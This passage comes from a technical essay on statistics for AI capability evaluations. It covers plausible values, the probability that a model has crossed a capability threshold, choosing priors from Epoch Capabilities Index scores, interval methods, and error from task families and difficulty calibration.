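Plausible values recovered the variance even from three items. Testing more pupils would not have removed the other methods' bias, which shrinks only as the test gets longer. However, Wu found that a standard correction for reliability fixed the EAP variance in all three cases. But plausible values also work for percentiles and for the share of pupils below a mark, without a special correction for each.

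Wu (2004), in *Plausible Values*, calls it an apparent paradox that one random draw per pupil does better here than the posterior mean. It arises because describing a group well and guessing each member's value well are different aims. A common mistake is to average each pupil's draws before calculating the group's standard deviation, which removes random variation that the calculation needs. In a simulated eight-item test, von Davier and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.97 from draws, against a true value of 0.99. When they averaged each pupil's five draws first, they got 0.88, almost the same as with EAP.

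### When the prior is wrong

So far the prior has matched the population. Marsman, Maris and colleagues (2016) proved in *What Can We Learn from Plausible Values?* that even with the wrong prior, the distribution of draws across the population converges on the true distribution of ability as the test gets longer. This requires only that the prior allow every ability that occurs in the population and that each test taker's posterior narrow to a point as items accumulate.

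The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The average divergence between the posteriors from the right prior and those from the wrong one equals the divergence between the two priors minus the divergence between the test results that the two priors predict. An extra test item can never make the predicted results harder to tell apart, so the average divergence between the posteriors shrinks or stays the same.

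Test length also matters. Marsman and colleagues simulated 10,000 people from a population with two peaks, for example one for boys and one for girls, and drew plausible values using a standard normal prior. The draws began to resemble the true population with 40 items but were visibly further off with 10.

They also analysed the PISA reading answers of 1,738 Canadian pupils. The true distribution of these pupils' abilities is unknown, so the benchmark was the distribution of draws based on all 26 items and a detailed prior built from pupils' backgrounds. They compared the share of draws below each ability level with the benchmark share and took the largest difference. With a standard normal prior, the largest difference was 24 percentage points with two items, 13 with eight and 5 with all 26. Estimating the prior's mean and variance from the data cut the eight-item figure to 3 points.

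That remedy needs a population. In a survey, analysts can compare the draws for thousands of pupils with the prior, and a clear mismatch shows that the prior is wrong. The draws for one AI model all come from one posterior, so they provide almost no check on the prior.

### One draw makes a bad score

Von Davier and colleagues write that plausible values were "never intended as" individual test scores, although American Institutes for Research's *Plausible Values Imputations* describes them as resembling such scores. Wu objects that using them as scores would be unfair, because two pupils with identical answers would get different marks.

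There is also a plain statistical objection. Given the answers and the prior, the true ability and a draw are two independent values from the same distribution. Each has a variance of σ² around the posterior mean, so

expected squared error of the posterior mean = σ²

expected squared error of one draw = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

In the ten-task example, the expected squared error is 0.37 for the EAP estimate and 0.74 for a single plausible value, which correspond to typical errors of 0.61 and 0.86. The noise in plausible values corrects the estimated spread of a population, but it only adds error to the estimate for a single system.

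Basing a threshold decision on a single draw would be absurd, because the verdict would depend on chance. For the model that solved seven tasks, a single draw would be above the cut score 32% of the time. Two evaluators with the same answers, prior and cut score who each took one draw would reach opposite verdicts 44% of the time.

Five draws are not much better. Mislevy's 1985 paper reports five draws for a respondent who got the first two of four arithmetic items right. The posterior had a mean of −0.22, and about 42% of it was above zero. The draws were 0.058, 0.333, −0.352, 0.009 and 0.176, so four of the five were above zero. Valid draws from this posterior would put at least four of five above zero about one time in ten. This did no harm in the survey, because there were also draws for 775 other respondents. But anyone who used these five to decide whether this person was above zero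 would have been badly misled.

### The probability of having crossed

The warning against individual scores doesn't rule out using the posterior distribution for an individual. *Estimating Population Characteristics*, a textbook chapter on plausible values, draws 10,000 plausible values for one pupil who scored 5 out of 10. The example's model allows only a few levels of ability. The pupil's posterior probability of being at the second highest level was 9.9%, and 10.2% of the draws were at that level. With that many draws, the histogram nearly matches the posterior.

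The mean of the draws approaches the EAP estimate as the number of draws grows. With K draws, the mean has an expected squared error of σ²(1 + 1/K), so with twenty draws the error is only 5% larger than EAP's. The textbook chapter recommends Warm's estimate for anyone who wants a single number for a pupil, whereas von Davier and colleagues consider EAP optimal for individuals. This is the same dispute about bias and average error.

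For a threshold, the more useful number is the share of the posterior at or above the cut score, called the crossing probability. Wu does something similar for populations, using the share of draws below a cut-point to estimate the area of the posteriors there. For one system, we can estimate the crossing probability by taking many draws from its posterior and calculating the share at or above the cut score. In the ten-task example, with a standard normal prior, the model that solved seven tasks has a probability of about 0.32 of having reached the threshold.

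| Tasks solved | EAP estimate | Crossing probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.93 | 0.92 |

Comparing the EAP estimate with the cut score turns this gradual rise into a single jump between seven and eight successes. The crossing probability also changes when the cut score moves slightly, whereas the EAP verdict often stays the same. A model with seven successes has an EAP estimate below the cut score whether the experts set the cut at 0.75 or 1.1, but its crossing probability is 0.48 at the lower cut and 0.26 at the higher one.

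Estimating the crossing probability p from K draws adds Monte Carlo error, which comes only from the random numbers. The typical size of this error is √(p(1 − p)/K).

| Draws | Typical error in the mean | Typical error in the crossing probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The five draws of a traditional survey are therefore too few for this purpose. The share above the cut score can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and in the example three or more of the five would be above it 19% of the time. A computer can make a thousand draws in a fraction of a second, so there is no reason to use only five.

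Reading the table as a measure of how well we know the model's ability would be a serious error, though. A thousand draws fix the mean of the posterior to within 0.02, but its standard deviation is still 0.61, because more draws add no data beyond the ten tasks the model attempted. For much the same reason, von Davier and colleagues warn against treating draws as repeated measurements of the same person.

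With a single ability scale, one can add up the posterior probabilities on the grid instead of drawing random numbers. This needs a finer grid than EAP does. The seven-point grid that gave a good EAP estimate has a point exactly at the cut of 1, with a posterior probability of 0.586. That point represents all abilities between 0.5 and 1.5, and half of that range is below the cut. Adding up everything from that point upward therefore gives a crossing probability of 0.66, about double the correct value of 0.32 from a fine grid. Counting only half of that point's probability lowers the sum to 0.37.

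In *Using posterior distributions to evaluate passing scores*, Wainer, Bradlow and Wang (2007) used posterior draws to check whether an exam and its passing score work well together. Reliability describes the test as a whole, so they wanted a measure of quality near the pass mark, where the critical decisions are made. Their solution was a passing curve across the entire range of scores. The crossing probabilities for five to ten successes are a small example of the same approach.

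Researchers have also begun to report posteriors for individual AI models. *Don’t Pass@𝑘* (2025) proposes replacing a language model's average score over a few trials with a posterior estimate of its underlying success probability and a credible interval, which is a range that contains a stated share of the posterior. This posterior is for a success rate rather than an ability on an item response scale.

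### Carrying the uncertainty into later calculations

An evaluator usually estimates a system's ability in order to calculate something else. If that calculation uses only the EAP estimate, it ignores the uncertainty around the estimate. Running the whole calculation once for each posterior draw carries that uncertainty into the spread of the results.

Surveys have a formula for this. The analyst calculates the statistic, such as a national average, from each of the K sets of draws and reports the mean of the K results. Its variance is

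average sampling variance + (1 + 1/K) × variance between the K results

The average sampling variance reflects the uncertainty from which pupils happened to take part, and the variance between the results reflects measurement error, the uncertainty about each pupil's ability. In a 1985 example, Mislevy estimated the average aptitude of a population from 776 young people who had each answered four items. The sampling variance was 0.0009, and the variance between the five results was 0.0008. Mislevy added the two without the factor of 1 + 1/K, which gave a standard error of 0.041. Ignoring the measurement error would have reduced it to 0.030.

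When the question is about one system, there is no sample of test takers, so the only variation is between draws. Suppose an attack takes five steps in a row, each of difficulty 1, and that at a given ability the steps succeed or fail independently. A system at the EAP estimate of 0.72 completes each step 43% of the time, and all five 1.5% of the time. Running the calculation on every draw and averaging gives 3.5%, so using only the EAP estimate understates the probability implied by the posterior by more than half. The average is higher because a few draws have high ability, and a system of ability 2 would complete the attack 21% of the time.

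Comparisons between models work the same way. Suppose an older model solved six of the ten tasks and a newer one solved seven. One can pair their draws at random and count how often the newer model's draw is higher. With the same prior for both, that happens about two-thirds of the time, so one extra success is only weak evidence of progress.

Schofield, Junker and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive Inference Using Latent Variables with Covariates*, found that the standard survey draws work well when ability is the outcome a researcher wants to explain, but give biased results when ability is used to predict something else. They trace the bias to the population model the survey organisation used to make the draws. Using draws from an AI evaluation to predict, say, how often models cause security incidents could have the same problem, and taking more draws would not fix it.

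## What should be assumed about a model before it is tested?

The crossing probability of 0.32 depends on the standard normal prior, which assumes that the model comes from a population with an average ability of 0. If the evaluator thinks an average of 1 is more realistic and keeps the standard deviation at 1, the same seven successes give an EAP estimate of 1.10 instead of 0.72, and a crossing probability of 0.56 instead of 0.32. The model is then more likely than not to be above the threshold.

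These new figures are exactly the ones for eight successes under the old prior. In the posterior, seven successes appear as a factor exp(7θ). A normal prior with mean μ and standard deviation τ contributes exp(μθ/τ²), along with a factor that is the same for every μ. Together they give

exp((7 + μ/τ²)θ)

so raising the prior mean by one unit has the same effect as solving 1/τ² more tasks. With a standard deviation of 1 that is one task, and with a standard deviation of 0.5 it is four.

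Moving the prior mean from 0 to 1 raises the estimate by 0.38 on the ten-task test, but would raise it by only about 0.06 on the hundred-task version, where one extra success hardly matters.

### Candidate priors for a real model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. Suppose an evaluator had needed a prior for that model and had only the index's scores as of 1 September. The table compares five options. The last column combines each prior with a hypothetical small-test estimate of 174 (standard error 3), by the weighted average used earlier for MAP.

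| Prior | Centre | Standard deviation | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, about 230 since early 2023 | 130 | 21 | 173 |
| The four models that set records in 2026 | 160 | 2.9 | 167 |
| The trend, extended to early November | 168 | 2.9 | 171 |
| Claude Fable 5, released in June | 162 | 2.0 | 166 |
| Flat | none | none | 174 |

(The September scores come from an older version of the index's statistics, so the comparison with 174 is approximate.)

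With a cut score of 170, the model would cross under three of these priors and fall short under the other two. The all-models prior has by far the worst centre, 44 points too low, but it is so wide that it barely changes the estimate. The prior based on recent record-setters lowers the estimate by 7 points because their scores are so close together, even though they seem a much more sensible comparison group. A narrow prior with a centre that is slightly off can therefore distort the estimate more than a wide one with a centre that is far off. But the width only helps if the test is fairly precise. With a standard error of 10 instead of 3, the all-models prior would lower the estimate by 8 points.

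Using the predecessor's score unchanged means assuming that the developer made no progress in five months. Epoch AI found that the scores of recent record-setters rose by 14 points a year. Adding five months of progress at that rate moves the centre from 162 to 168, which is also the trend's forecast. The trend did best of the informative priors, but 174 was roughly at the top of its 90% prediction interval.

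A prior can also fall between flat and informative. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory tasks, used weakly informative priors, which gently keep estimates within a reasonable range. In the ten-task example, a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 would be weakly informative.

An evaluator can also base the prior on the new model's own results on other tests. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two underlying numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation on benchmarks the models shared. It then predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using only older models' results and five scores from each new one. The median error was 4.83 percentage points. I expect this approach to be more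 accurate than a prior based only on the developer or the release date, at least for a capability that resembles the benchmarks. However, predictions were more reliable when the data included similar models and recent ones, and the data may include neither for a model that makes a large jump in capability.

### Are AI models draws from one population?

All these priors except the flat one treat the new model as comparable to earlier models. Members of a group are exchangeable if nothing known about them before the test makes one ranking of their abilities more likely than another. Pupils are nearly exchangeable to an examiner who knows only their names, but AI models are far from exchangeable, because anyone who knows their release dates can make a good guess at the ranking.

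Many models are also closely related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examines 21 public models with the architecture of Llama-7B, a small model from Meta. Six were trained from scratch, and the other 15 are modified versions of those six. If the six families were equal in size and abilities within each family had a correlation of 0.8, an estimate of the population's average ability based on all 21 models would be about as precise as one based on seven unrelated models. Models from different developers can also be related. The same paper found that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B.

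Models from different developers differ in their particular strengths as well as in their general capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that Claude models did better than their general capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers call this weak evidence of specialisation. If the models do specialise in this way, a prior for coding ability based on Gemini models would be too low for a Claude model of the same general capability.

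The usual remedy is a hierarchical model. *Computational Typology* (2025) uses one for human languages, which also come in families: each language has a component that it shares with its family and a component of its own. For AI models one could write

ability = trend at the release date + developer's usual departure from the trend + model's own departure

and only the last part would need to be exchangeable. This seems to me the right structure, but there is little data to fit it with. The trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rests on 13 record-setters. Ten of them came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, so among record-setters Anthropic's usual departure would rest on a single model. The languages study had similar trouble with one of its correlations, which it estimated at 0.50 with a credible interval from −0.67 to 0.98.

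### How older models bias the result toward "not crossed"

If abilities rise steadily and a prior pools the models of the past few years evenly, its centre is out of date by half that period. If scores rise 14 points a year, a prior based on the record-setting models of the past two years would be centred about 14 points too low for the newest one. Adding older models makes the prior look better supported but lowers its centre further. The error is always an underestimate, so it leads to missed threshold crossings.

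A trend prior removes this lag as long as the pace doesn't change. But Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. On the ECI, the record rose by 6 points a year among earlier models and by 14 among reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 143. Even when fitted afterwards, the trend for earlier models gave about 134 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval up to 139.

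Where ability is rising, a prior based on past models will usually be too low for a frontier model, and it fits worst for the model most likely to cross a threshold. However, Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up in AI progress may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, so a prior based on a general capability index could be too high for some dangerous capabilities.

A prior that is both too low and too confident can make the test pointless. Suppose the evaluator of the ten-task test is quite sure that models have abilities near 0, and so chooses a prior standard deviation of 0.5. Even if a model solves all ten tasks, the probability that it has crossed the threshold is then only 0.37, so no result on this test could make crossing more likely than not.

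### Identical answers, different verdicts

In education, a well-known objection to priors that differ by group is that they make a pupil's score depend on how other pupils did. Suppose the prior is centred at 1 for pupils from strong schools and at 0 for pupils from weak schools. If one pupil from each group gets seven answers right, their scores are 1.10 and 0.72, and with a pass mark of 1, only the first passes. Most people would consider this unfair even if the scores were more accurate on average. Bock and Mislevy's defence of EAP in personnel decisions therefore required all candidates to have the same prior.

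The same thing can happen to AI developers. If priors are based on predecessors, a company with a strong record could have to add safeguards after seven successes, while a newcomer with the same result would not. But an exam awards something a pupil can deserve, whereas a threshold test estimates a danger. An AI model has no right to be judged only on its own answers, and the public is worse off if the evaluator throws away relevant information. People in other fields who must decide from little data accept the use of prior information. Draft guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, covers combining it with trial results and says the approach may be especially valuable when there are few patients. Guidance from AFIT, the US Air Force's graduate school, recommends similar methods to defence officials who must decide whether a system under test has the capabilities they need.

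I think the reply succeeds as far as the model is concerned, but it doesn't fully answer the companies, which have money at stake and in some cases choose the prior themselves. A developer that wants to avoid a costly safeguard could pick a comparison group of weak models, or benefit from having underestimated its previous model. One solution is to set the same rule for every developer before the test, such as a trend based on public scores. If the rule takes account of a company's past models, companies could still end up with different priors, but none could choose its prior after seeing the answers.

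### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a working example

The ECI shows what these choices look like in practice. Epoch AI switched it to a Bayesian model in 2026, and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models as the reasons. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of an AI model on a benchmark is

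μ = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter curve, with a whole benchmark in place of a single item. The slope matters a lot. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

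A benchmark score is a fraction, not a success or a failure, so the likelihood uses a beta distribution, which covers the range between 0 and 1. Its mean is μ and its standard deviation is

2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

where σ is a noise level that the index estimates for each benchmark. If σ is 0.1, scores typically vary by 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%, but by only about 4 points around 95%. A beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first changes those to 0.001 and 0.999.

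Epoch AI uses a flat prior on capability between −50 and 50, on a raw scale that it later converts into ECI points. The prior doesn't depend on a model's release date, developer or computing power. This suits Epoch AI because it also uses the index to measure the pace of progress, and building a trend into the prior would mean partly assuming the answer. An evaluator deciding about one model doesn't have this reason to leave the trend out.

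A flat prior can produce extreme estimates on a short test. If we used this one for the ten-task example, a model that solved every task would have an EAP estimate of about 27, because the answers set no upper limit on its ability and the estimate falls roughly halfway to the prior's upper bound. The prior also makes a strong assumption about ability. It puts a 94% probability on abilities below −3 or above 3, where a model would almost always fail or almost always succeed on a task of difficulty 0. Epoch AI limits the problem by leaving out any model with fewer than four scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Four such scores can usually outweigh the prior, although a qualifying model's scores near 0 and 1 are also included in its estimate.

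The older version of the index had no explicit prior. Ho and colleagues minimised the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values, and this penalty works like a normal prior centred on zero. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* still uses a small penalty when it estimates a model's capability in mathematics or software from as few as two benchmarks.

To fit the Bayesian version, a computer draws thousands of sets of values for all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Epoch AI rescales each draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model's published score is the mean of its draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

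This interval has a 90% probability of containing the model's capability relative to those two anchors, if the statistical model and its priors are right. The anchors have no interval because they define the scale, not because Epoch AI knows their abilities perfectly. Epoch AI warns that a model's score may shift when new models and results are added to the fit, and that the anchors may change. An evaluator who set a cut score in ECI points would therefore have to say which version of the index they used.

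Choices other than the prior can matter too. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points to the replacement of perfect scores with 0.999. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, replacing a perfect score with 0.999 implies a capability 6.9 raw units above the benchmark's difficulty, while replacing it with 0.99 implies a capability 4.6 units above.

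### Which priors would reverse the decision?

Since no prior is clearly right, an evaluator can repeat the calculation with several priors and see whether the verdict changes. This is called a prior sensitivity analysis. It gives the following results for the model that solved seven of the ten tasks.

| Prior | Probability of crossing before the test | After the test | EAP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
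| Mean 0, SD 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Mean 0, SD 1 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Mean 0, SD 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| Mean 1, SD 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Mean 2, SD 1 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.50 |
| Flat from −50 to 50 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 1.20 |

Doubling the prior's standard deviation reverses the EAP verdict, even if the mean stays at 0. The second column also shows how much of each answer came from the prior. The test raised the probability only from 0.50 to 0.56 when the prior was centred at 1, and lowered it when the prior was centred at 2, because seven successes were slightly fewer than that prior predicted.

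One can also find the prior at which the verdict would change. Suppose the evaluator declares the threshold crossed when the crossing probability is at least 0.5, and the prior's standard deviation stays at 1. Raising the prior mean by 1 has exactly the same effect as one more success, so the mean needed to declare a crossing falls by 1 with each additional task solved.

| Tasks solved | Prior mean needed for a crossing probability of 0.5 |
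|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 0.8 |
| 8 | −0.2 |
| 9 | −1.2 |
| 10 | −2.2 |

After seven successes, the verdict depends on whether the prior mean is above or below 0.8. Reasonable people could easily disagree about that for a new model, so the test has not settled the question. After nine successes, someone could still say that the model had probably not crossed the threshold only if they thought the average model had an ability below −1.2 and would solve fewer than three of these ten tasks.

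## Which sources of error does the usual interval leave out?

For the model that solved seven of the ten tasks, the maximum likelihood estimate of ability was 1.12, with a standard error of 0.78. That standard error measures only chance variation in the result. The calculation assumes that the difficulties are exactly right, that the Rasch curve holds, that the tasks have nothing in common beyond the ability they measure, that the grading is perfect and that the model performed as well as it could. These assumptions rarely all hold in a real test, and more testing fixes only some of the problems.

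| Source of error | Do more runs reduce it? | Do more tasks reduce it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance from run to run | Yes | Yes | |
| Which tasks the test contains | No | Yes | |
| Tasks grouped in families | No | Mainly if they come from new families | Data on similar families |
| Estimated difficulties | No | Partly | More systems to calibrate on |
| Wrong response curve | No | No, but it becomes easier to notice | A better model |
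| Grader error | Only random slips | Only random slips | Checking by hand |
| Prompt and scaffold | No | Partly | Several versions |
| Weak elicitation | No | No | More effort to get the best from the model |

### Zero, seven and ten successes out of ten

Many evaluators report a success rate instead of an ability. Their usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. For a success rate p on n tasks it is

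p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In 2024, when most published benchmark scores had no error bars, Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommended intervals of this kind, with a correction for questions that share a passage of text. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argued against using them with fewer than a few hundred questions. The table compares the normal interval with three alternatives. Wilson's interval is a better approximation, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution, and the Bayesian interval uses a prior that makes all success rates equally likely.

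| 95% interval | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | 42% to 98% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 40% to 89% | 72% to 100% |
| Exact | 0% to 31% | 35% to 93% | 69% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 0% to 28% | 39% to 89% | 72% to 100% |

The methods differ only moderately at seven successes out of ten. The normal interval has no width at zero or ten successes, even though ten tasks leave the true success rate uncertain. It also extends above 100% after eight or nine successes and below zero after one or two.

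Suppose a model with a true success rate of 90% takes a ten-task test. It solves all ten tasks 35% of the time, and the normal interval is then a single point at 100%. Overall, the 95% normal interval contains the true rate only 65% of the time, while Wilson's contains it 93% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the observed results, also gives a single point at 100% when the model solves every task, because resampling ten successes always gives ten successes.

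Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well at every size, and the exact interval was wider than necessary. The simulation somewhat favored the Bayesian method because it drew the true success rates from the distribution that the method used as its prior. In further simulations with other distributions, though, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. For a test of ten tasks, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals are both sensible choices.

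### A hundred runs of ten tasks

These intervals assume that the results are independent, which is reasonable for one attempt at each of ten unrelated tasks but not for repeated attempts at the same task.

Generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory, divides the variation in scores among its sources. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, apply it to exams in which several raters mark each answer. If several graders score every system s on every task t, and g stands for the grader, the variance of a single score is

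σ²(s) + σ²(t) + σ²(g) + σ²(st) + σ²(sg) + σ²(tg) + σ²(stg)

The first term is the real difference between systems, and the rest is error. Some tasks are harder for everyone, which is σ²(t), and some suit one system better than another, which is σ²(st). The grader terms work the same way, and the last term also absorbs whatever is left over, including chance from run to run. For an average over n tasks and m graders, the error variance is

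[σ²(t) + σ²(st)]/n + [σ²(g) + σ²(sg)]/m + [σ²(tg) + σ²(stg)]/(nm)

When two systems attempt the same tasks and have the same graders, σ²(t), σ²(g) and σ²(tg) affect both equally and drop out of the comparison, but they remain when one system is compared with a fixed cut score.

For one system, perfect grading and r runs of each task, the formula reduces to

σ²(task)/n + σ²(run)/(nr)

where σ²(task) is the variance of the system's true success rate from one task to another. Extra runs shrink only the second term.

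Suppose the evaluator runs the model 100 times on each of the ten tasks. The model solves five tasks every time, two tasks never, and the other three 90, 70 and 40 times, for a total of 700 successes in 1,000 attempts. The variance between tasks is 0.173, and the average variance between runs of the same task is 0.054. The table shows the standard error of the success rate for this design and for others with the same two variances.

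| Tasks | Runs per task | Total attempts | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 13.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 |

Running each of the ten tasks 100 times instead of once reduces the standard error by only an eighth. With ten tasks, a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, so it spans 40% to 100%. Treating the 1,000 attempts as independent would give an interval of 67% to 73%.

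Whether the wide interval is the right one depends on which kind of accuracy is being estimated. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of questions like them. In the example, the 100 runs give benchmark accuracy to within 1.4 points either way. But a capability threshold concerns more than the ten tasks tested, so a threshold decision needs generalized accuracy and therefore the wide interval.

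The share of error that comes from variation between runs, rather than from the choice of tasks, differs from test to test. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of this work, a group of language models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", two parts of a reasoning benchmark. Their results on "Penguins in a Table" varied less between runs but more between questions than their results on "Formal Fallacies". An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore spend more of it on new questions for "Penguins in a Table" and on repeated runs for "Formal Fallacies".

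Item response theory improves on these figures because the task difficulties already account for the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others. At an ability of 1.12, with one run per task, the variance of the score is 1.64. In the example, chance from run to run contributes 0.54, and the remaining 1.10 comes from tasks that suit this model unusually well or badly for their difficulty. With 100 runs per task, the variance is 1.10 + 0.54/100, or about 1.11, and the standard error of the ability is √1.11/1.64, or 0.64.

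The standard error falls from 0.78 to 0.64, and a rough 95% interval still runs from −0.1 to 2.4. Software that treated all the attempts as independent would give a standard error of 0.08 and an interval from 0.97 to 1.27.

### Tasks that come in families

Test designers often write several tasks around one idea, such as five break-ins to similar websites. A model that knows the trick solves most of them, so five successes may be little more evidence than one. With equal families of m tasks, the variance of the average score grows by a factor known as the design effect:

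1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two results from the same family.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on two benchmarks. One of them, GSM-Symbolic, turns school mathematics questions into templates and fills in different names and numbers. Qiu had a small language model answer them and repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from the results. With one problem from each of 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was no wider for the ten-template tests, so it contained the true score in only 51% of them.

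The other benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Its typical correlation was only 0.037, compared with 0.74 for the templates. Still, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

These two values of ρ give very different standard errors in the running example. Suppose its ten tasks form two families of five. With a correlation of 0.037, the design effect is 1.15 and the standard error rises from 0.78 to 0.84. With 0.74, the design effect is 4.0, the ten tasks give about as much information as two and a half independent ones, and the standard error rises to 1.55. The correlation for families of agent tasks probably falls somewhere between, because their tasks have more in common than a repository's but differ by more than a few numbers. Good difficulty estimates can lower the correlation.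 When Qiu adjusted for difficulty, the typical repository correlation fell to 0.012.

A common remedy is to resample whole families instead of single tasks, as METR does for its time horizons, but this requires enough families. In Qiu's experiments, the resulting intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. Qiu instead estimates ρ from other data, such as earlier systems' results, and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for the success rate on a single attempt. For the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, which matters more when an attacker can keep trying, coverage was only 76% with ten templates.

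Hierarchical models, which suit families of AI models, can also handle families of tasks. For one system, a simple version is

log odds of success = ability − difficulty + family effect + task effect

with each kind of effect drawn from a distribution whose spread the model estimates. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, developed a Bayesian framework of this kind at the UK AI Security Institute, for both question-and-answer benchmarks and tests of agents. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares such models with simpler methods. Ignoring the grouping biased the performance estimates and could create spurious differences between AI models. The hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were also four times less sensitive to which data were available than those from resampling.

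A hierarchical model can't make up for missing families, though. With two families, the answers contain almost no information about how much families differ, so the estimated spread will depend mostly on the prior. If the prior allows for large differences, the interval will at least reflect this uncertainty.

### Difficulties that someone had to estimate

In practice, an evaluator has only estimates of the ten difficulties, and most analysts treat such estimates as exact when they use the formulas.

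Suppose each difficulty has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, roughly what calibrating on 20 systems would give. The ability estimate shifts by a weighted average of the ten errors, with the most informative tasks counting most. Because the errors largely cancel, the shift has a standard deviation of only 0.17. Combining this with the original 0.78 gives √(0.78² + 0.17²), or 0.80, a negligible increase.

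A shared error is much worse. If all ten difficulties are 0.5 too high, perhaps because the people who timed the tasks were unusually slow, the ability estimate is also 0.5 too high. A longer test with the same flaw would have the same error and a narrower interval.

Psychometricians have several ways of carrying calibration error into an individual score. The simplest to explain uses multiple imputation. One draws a plausible set of difficulties, computes the posterior for the test taker, draws an ability from it, and repeats. The collected draws then reflect both kinds of uncertainty. Liu and Yang (2018), in *Bootstrap-Calibrated Interval Estimates for Latent Variable Scores in Item Response Theory*, propose correcting the interval's end points instead:

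1. Draw a plausible value from the posterior based on the estimated item parameters.
2. Simulate a new calibration data set from those parameters, and estimate the parameters again from it.
3. Recompute the test taker's posterior with the new parameters, and note what share of it lies below the plausible value.
4. Repeat many times. If calibration error were negligible, 2.5% of the noted shares would be below 0.025.
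5. If they aren't, find the value that 2.5% of the shares do fall below, and use it in place of 0.025 to set the interval's lower end. Set the upper end the same way.

Liu and Yang found that one round of this correction was often enough when the calibration sample had 250 people, but evaluators of AI models often have far fewer systems to calibrate on.

*Improving reliability estimation in cognitive diagnosis modeling* studies tests that sort people by which skills they have mastered. Treating the item parameters as exact made the tests look more reliable than they were, particularly with small samples or few items. The paper warns that this could lead someone to conclude that a test classifies people accurately enough when it doesn't.

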